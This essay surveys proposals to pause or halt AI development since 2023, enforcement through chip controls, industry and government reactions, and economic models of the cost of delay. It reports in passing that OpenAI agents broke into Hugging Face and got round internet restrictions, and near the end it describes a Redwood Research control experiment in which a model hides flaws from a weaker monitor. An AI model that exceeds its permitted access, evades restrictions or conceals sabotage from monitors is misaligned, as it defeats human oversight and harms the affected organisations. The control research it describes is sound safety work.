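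Smuggling is another problem. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips had reached China illegally in the previous year. Ordinary traders moved those chips while enforcement was fairly weak, so a registry with regular checks might stop more smuggling. But chips that have already disappeared could be used in a secret project for years.

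Governments could lower the limit as methods improve, but the limit would eventually cover computers that universities and small businesses use for harmless work. Or they could restrict research into better methods, which would bring back Joy's original proposal and its difficulties. A halt to large training runs would slow this research somewhat, because engineers often need big experiments to learn whether an idea works. So governments could enforce a halt by controlling hardware for some years, but probably not for ever, which is much more useful to people who want a moratorium than to people who want to give AI up.

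### The calls to stop or slow AI since 2023

The first large appeal after ChatGPT was the pause letter of March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, published it a week after GPT-4 came out. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who had registered his own AI company that month. The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to one, but no leading laboratory paused.

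The institute organised a shorter statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Bengio signed again, alongside Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and, eventually, more than 100,000 others. The statement specified when the ban could end but not how anyone would enforce it.

MIRI, which had by then lost faith that AI could be built safely, published a draft treaty by its researchers the following month that dealt with enforcement in detail. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s. At the rate assumed above, sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so anyone cheating with an unmonitored cluster would progress very slowly. The draft also restricts research into more efficient methods, because such methods would weaken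 the limit.

In July 2026, people inside the industry made a more modest request than a halt. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories' companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and the signatories feared that AI could then advance too quickly for anyone to control the results. The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later 1,386. One supporter commented alongside the letter that the effort would work only if countries undertook it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

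This was a change from 2000, when most of Joy's colleagues thought he was exaggerating. It also partly met the condition in the 2015 survey that people in the field would have to believe in any rules.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models so that safety work could keep up, though he expected progress to still seem fast. His first step was for companies to let in outside evaluators. He also wanted democratic governments and the industry to regulate the pace together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

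| Call | What should stop or slow | Who would enforce it | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, April 2000 | The most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics | Inspectors under treaties, and scientists themselves | He did not say |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The laboratories, or governments if they refused | After at least six months |
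| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| MIRI's draft treaty, November 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | A coalition led by the United States and China | When people can build superintelligence safely |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Governments, once they have the tools | Not applicable |
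| Amodei, September 2026 | The speed at which models improve | Companies at first, then governments | No date |

All the later calls are narrower than Joy's, and the narrowest come from the people with the most power to slow AI down. Only the MIRI draft explains in detail how one country could check on another.

### What companies and governments did

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories responded to Amodei's essay by endorsing a slower pace of development, all within nine hours on Saturday 12 September. These endorsements did not require them to do anything, but some companies had also begun to pause. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026). In late September, it halted training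 of its most capable models again after an agent got round its internet restrictions, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026).

These pauses are evidence against the claim that no company will stop while its rivals continue. But OpenAI was responding to failures in its own security. It alone decided when to stop and when to resume, and nobody outside the company could have enforced the pause.

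President Trump opposed slowing the AI industry, according to the Associated Press (September 2026) in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. On 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios (September 2026) in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could help two countries that already wanted to verify a slowdown, but neither the United States nor China had agreed to slow down.

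On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for laws, arguing that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. Companies would have to assess risks when they begin training a model, using it internally or releasing it, and regulators could block any of these steps. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. He had decided that self-regulation was inadequate because a single company that refused to cooperate could endanger everyone.

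Amodei would rather limit models' capabilities than computing, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A regulator would block a model that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety, though he proposed no figures. Such a threshold tracks the danger more closely than a computing limit does, and it doesn't weaken as algorithms improve. But inspectors can check it only by testing the model, which requires the company's cooperation and usually happens after much of the training is over. A foreign government can count another country's data centres, but it would need extensive access to test that country's secret models. Capability limits therefore suit a national law better than a treaty between rivals.

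He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* quotes him calling this substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public two weeks earlier, and on the day of the announcement they rose by more than 10 percent, recovering from a fall the week before. Investors evidently did not panic at a six-week delay, but they might react differently to a delay of two years. According to Diario TI, Amodei described the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

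Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, still rejected a halt, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. The first is the old argument that countries will not agree to stop. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic was itself racing to superintelligence, which induces others to race too. That is a fair criticism of a company that cites the race as a reason not to stop, although one company's withdrawal would not end the race.

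Hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it was far beyond human understanding. Joy had much the same worry after reading Kaczynski. The permanent ceiling Altman and Brockman proposed is in principle closer to relinquishment than a pause is.

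Congress now has a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, Common Dreams reports. The Democrats' large gains in the November elections made some safety legislation more likely, but a ban by one country would not solve the hardest problem, which is reaching an agreement with China.

Export controls may advance sooner. At the end of November lawmakers were negotiating to add several chip measures to a defence bill that had to pass before the end of the year. According to The Business Times, one would require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips sold abroad. Its supporters want to keep China behind, not to halt AI development. Knowing where the chips are would still give a government part of what it needs to verify a halt, but the measure might also make China less willing to join one.

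## What would a halt cost, and would it weaken defence?

Max More's moral objection to relinquishment was that people would die while they waited for cures. This objection is stronger the more effective a halt is, and governments could now probably enforce a halt on AI for some years by controlling chips. He never estimated how many people a delay would kill, but a rough estimate is easy to make.

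### Ten years of deaths

Suppose he was right that advanced technology would end disease and ageing. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. A ten-year halt would therefore cost the lives of at most about 7.5 percent of the people now alive, or 600 million. Extinction would kill everyone. So for people alive today, the halt breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 7.5 percentage points, for example from 20 percent to 12.5. (The exact figure is slightly lower, because some of those who die waiting would have died in the disaster anyway.)

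If the risk is 30 percent, as Leslie thought, the halt would have to remove only a quarter of it to be worth it. If the risk is 5 percent, a ten-year halt can't be worth it on these terms, even if it removes all of the risk.

The calculation favours More because it assumes the technology would prevent every death. If it prevented only half of them, the break-even figure would fall to just under 4 points. If medical research continued during the halt, so that cures came only two years late, the figure would be 1.5 points. A longer halt is harder to justify. A fifty-year halt would have to cut the risk by about 50 points, because roughly half of the people now alive will die in that time. The cut also has to last, because a halt achieves little if people build the same dangerous machine ten years later.

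The average hides a conflict between young and old. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 1 percent chance of dying in the next ten years, so waiting would be worthwhile for her if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. An 80-year-old has roughly an even chance of dying in that time and would need a cut of about 50 points.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, made a similar calculation in much more detail. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and thinks Russian roulette is the wrong analogy. People now alive can expect about 40 more years on average. If they permanently had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. If the choice is between superintelligence now and never, accepting a risk *x* would therefore increase their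 life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means any risk below 97 percent.

That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

People can also wait while researchers make the machine safer. Bostrom assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a constant proportion each year, and finds that the best time to wait is

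*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. In words, people should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work saves more lives than the year costs. With a risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, he gets a wait of eight months. With a risk of 50 percent, the wait is a little over nine years.

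He sets the death rate before superintelligence at 2.5 percent a year by dividing one by 40 years. But death rates rise with age, and only about 0.75 percent of people will die this year. With that rate in the same formula, the best wait for a risk of 20 percent is about eleven years instead of eight months. (The true wait would be slightly shorter, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.) So at moderate levels of risk, much of his case for hurrying comes from his simplified death rate.

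The results also depend on how much people care about the distant future. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year is worth taking immediately if a year of life in the far future counts as much as a year now. If people discount future years by 3 percent annually, they should wait 29 years. With the same discount, they should go ahead immediately if life after superintelligence is twice as good.

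Bostrom advises developing the capability quickly and then pausing before using it fully, usually for months or a few years. He expects researchers to learn most about safety once they have the actual system to test. The advice makes sense if developers can still stop at that point. But he admits that the leading companies are only a few months apart, so a company that paused alone would soon lose its lead.

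The mathematician Olle Häggström found this abhorrent and, in *Full speed ahead*, called it accelerationism. He was 58 and included his own chances of reaching 65 in the argument. Bostrom does list many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, a pause that exempts military projects could move AI research from companies into secret weapons programmes. But he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

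### Wealth and survival

In a 2024 paper called "The A.I. Dilemma", the economist Charles Jones of Stanford University studied a similar choice between wealth and survival. He imagined an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as people would accept a 1 percent chance of death for a 10 percent rise in income. They would refuse once they valued a year of life at more than ten times their annual income. Jones assumes they start at six times, so they would accept the risk at first.

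As people get richer, they value life more highly compared with money, and the extinction risk they would accept from AI depends on how quickly this happens. Under one standard assumption, people would run the AI for 40 years, become about 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If extra money loses value somewhat faster, they would stop after four or five years and accept a risk of about 4 percent. But Jones also found, as Bostrom notes, that people should tolerate far more risk if AI lowers death rates too. So unless people still want more money almost as much once they are rich, wealth alone is a poor reason to risk extinction, and the case for hurrying depends mostly on medicine.

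In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner used another economic model to argue that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth could shorten this period. This is an argument against stopping economic growth in general, and it is weaker against halting the particular technology that creates most of the danger.

### People who do not exist yet

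Bostrom's 2026 calculation counts only people alive now. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the online forum LessWrong, he wrote that he would not argue that this is the correct view.

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Nick Bostrom also estimated how many people might live if humanity spread to other stars. There could be so many that every year of delay loses an enormous number of possible lives. He still concluded that safety matters much more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades loses a tiny part of that future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, 1 percent of it is ten million years. He therefore thought that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

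On this view, a ten-year halt would be worth having if it cut the risk by one part in a hundred million, as long as humanity survived the wait. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the danger from AI against the other dangers people face during a delay. If nuclear war, engineered diseases and all other dangers besides AI carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work reduces the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. If only people alive now count, the reduction has to be nearer 0.75 points.

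Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble, even for humanity as a whole. He added that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks. Giving these people better safety methods might therefore not make the world safer, because they could use them to launch sooner.

### A pause and a permanent halt

Someone who accepts "Astronomical Waste" has equally strong reasons to support a long pause and to oppose a permanent halt. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom included futures in which humanity survives but can never develop much further. In one of these, which he called "technological arrest", the technology proves too difficult. HeFseparately described a deliberate halt, in which a world government or some other stable social order stops progress. His example was a religious or ecological movement that takes over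 the world and stays in power through surveillance or mind control. He thought all such outcomes were much less likely than sudden extinction.

A permanent halt loses everything the technology could ever provide, whereas a pause loses only some years of it. Suppose that a future with safe superintelligence would be 100 times as good as the best future without it. A permanent ban would then be the better choice only if the risk of extinction was above 99 percent, assuming nothing else could destroy humanity. A very small reduction in risk could justify a pause of a century. Supporters of a permanent ban must either think disaster almost certain or, like McKibben, deny that the future with superintelligence would be better at all. Joy set no time limit, so it was never clear whether he needed to justify a pause or a permanent ban.

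The difference is smaller for people who count only those alive now. Bostrom pointed out in the same paper that they might regard even a smooth transition in eighty years' time as an existential disaster if nearly everyone alive now died before it happened, but he left the question open.

A permanent halt would also leave humanity to face its other dangers without help from AI. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, asked what people should do if an AI had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone but humanity had a 60 percent chance of dying out without it. He thought abstaining might still be best in the long term, depending on the details. He also suggested that reducing poverty and other dangers would make the gamble less tempting, since desperate people take larger risks.

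A pause could become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. When the agreed end date arrived, the people in charge would probably be neither very old nor very ill, so they might prefer to wait a little longer, and their successors might do the same. This is a real danger if a single world authority controls the technology. If several companies and governments are eager to resume, it seems less likely, and the pause is more likely to end too early.

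### The active shield

Supporters of continued research also argued that a halt would leave people undefended. The most ambitious defence proposed in the debate was Drexler's "active shield", a system of nanomachines that would patrol the environment and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells destroy germs. The shield would have to cope with intelligent enemies as well as accidents, so he expected its designers to develop attacks and defences against each other on a laboratory scale until they found a defence that reliably won.

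Joy had dismissed the shield because it might attack the living world. His claim that nothing could prevent this is too strong. A shield made of machines that can't copy themselves could do only limited damage before somebody stopped making them. But those machines might be too slow against an enemy that doubles every few minutes. If the defending machines could copy themselves, they would have the same dangerous ability as their targets.

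Bostrom thought a destructive replicator would probably be considerably easier to build than a shield against it, so there would be a period in which people could attack but not defend. Even after that, two countries with nanotechnology might each have a reason to strike first. A writer in Nanotechnology Now in 2004 called the shield "seemingly suicidal", though he was troubled that he had nothing better to suggest and described his own alternative as insane in its way.

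Max More's warning that a halt would disarm responsible people applies well to an active shield, since nobody could build one without nanotechnology. But many defences require no dangerous research. Good ventilation and masks protect people against an engineered virus even if the people who make them don't know how to design such a virus.

A broad halt could still have done great harm. On 11 January 2020, Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19. Two days later the American company Moderna had designed a vaccine, without a sample of the virus. If the world had given up genetic engineering in 2000, nobody could have made that vaccine. Joy didn't want to give up all of it, but in 2000 few people would have guessed that the research behind the vaccine mattered so much.

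### Computer viruses

Kurzweil's more practical reason to trust in defence was the history of computer viruses. When they first appeared, people feared that they would destroy the networks they spread through, but programmers developed antivirus software and other protections, which he compared to an immune system. He put the damage from viruses at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit of computers and the internet.

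Kurzweil gave no calculation, and the figure is doubtful. The research firm Computer Economics estimated that viruses cost the world about $17 billion in 2000. For this to be less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit, the benefit would have to exceed $17 trillion, about half of everything the world produced that year. Such damage estimates are crude and may be too high. Still, he was right that people gained far more from computers than they lost to viruses, and this remains true after much worse attacks. The NotPetya attack of 2017, which began in Ukraine and spread through companies around the world, did about $10 billion of damage, according to an American government estimate.

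Kurzweil expected critics to reply that computer viruses don't kill people, but he thought this strengthened his case. He argued that people release computer viruses partly because they are seldom deadly, and that the response is fairly relaxed for the same reason. He expected a "vastly more intense" response to something that could kill on a large scale.

Covid-19 was a fair test of this prediction. Governments spent enormous sums, and regulators first authorised a vaccine less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. But the pandemic had caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021, according to the World Health Organization, so even an intense response can come too late. An antivirus company can protect millions of computers overnight, and an owner can erase an infected machine and restore the files from a backup, but neither is possible with people.

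Years of small losses are also weak evidence of the chance of extinction, so even a correct figure of 0.1 percent for average damage would not show that the world was safe from engineered diseases or AI.

### Where defence has kept up

Defence has done best against natural disease. Vaccines eliminated smallpox, and clean water and antibiotics have saved far more lives than modern travel has taken by spreading germs. Defence has done worst against nuclear weapons. Eighty years after Hiroshima, no country can reliably stop a large missile attack, and governments rely on threatening to retaliate. Engineered diseases lie between the two. Doctors have good general methods, but the altered mousepox virus killed half the vaccinated mice.

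In computing, defence has kept up with attacks well enough for most people, though it often fails because people are slow to use it. In May 2017 a program called WannaCry disabled computers in British hospitals, two months after Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw it exploited. The security firm Mandiant found that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly announced flaw in 2018 and 2019, but five days in 2023.

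AI now helps both attackers and defenders in computer security. In August 2025, at a contest organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency, AI systems found 54 of 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software. They repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $150 a task. Three months later Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, although only a few of the attacks succeeded. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

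Kurzweil's analogy therefore still holds for ordinary crime, but it is weaker for AI. Most computer viruses repeat a fixed set of actions, so a defender who has seen one can recognise its copies, but an AI agent can try a different attack when the first one fails.

A halt to more powerful AI might help defenders of software. A program contains a limited number of flaws that today's models can find. If the models stopped improving, companies could use them to search their own software before releasing it, and would gradually run out of flaws to repair. If a stronger model arrives every few months, it may find new flaws before hospitals and factories have repaired the old ones. The argument fails if attackers secretly continue to build stronger models, so More's warning still applies. It also doesn't cover fraud that works by deceiving people, which software repairs can't prevent.

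Some of the evidence that would settle the matter is fairly easy to collect. Security firms could measure whether the time it takes to repair a newly discovered flaw on most computers is falling faster than the time attackers need to exploit it. Researchers could pit AI attackers against AI defenders on the same computer systems, with equal budgets, and repeat the contest with each new generation of models. If the defenders' results improved, Kurzweil's confidence would look justified, at least for attacks on computers.

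Defence against an AI that is trying to escape human control is harder to test. In 2023 researchers at Redwood Research, a safety laboratory in California, instructed a strong model to hide flaws in the code it wrote, and used a weaker, trusted model and a small amount of human checking to catch them. Their best methods worked much better than simple ones. The important thing to measure is how well these methods work as the gap between the two models grows. If weaker models keep catching the flaws, developers have a defence that can improve along with the danger. If they catch fewer flaws with each generation, building stronger models will weaken the defence, and the case for a pause will not depend on anyone's estimate of the risk of extinction.
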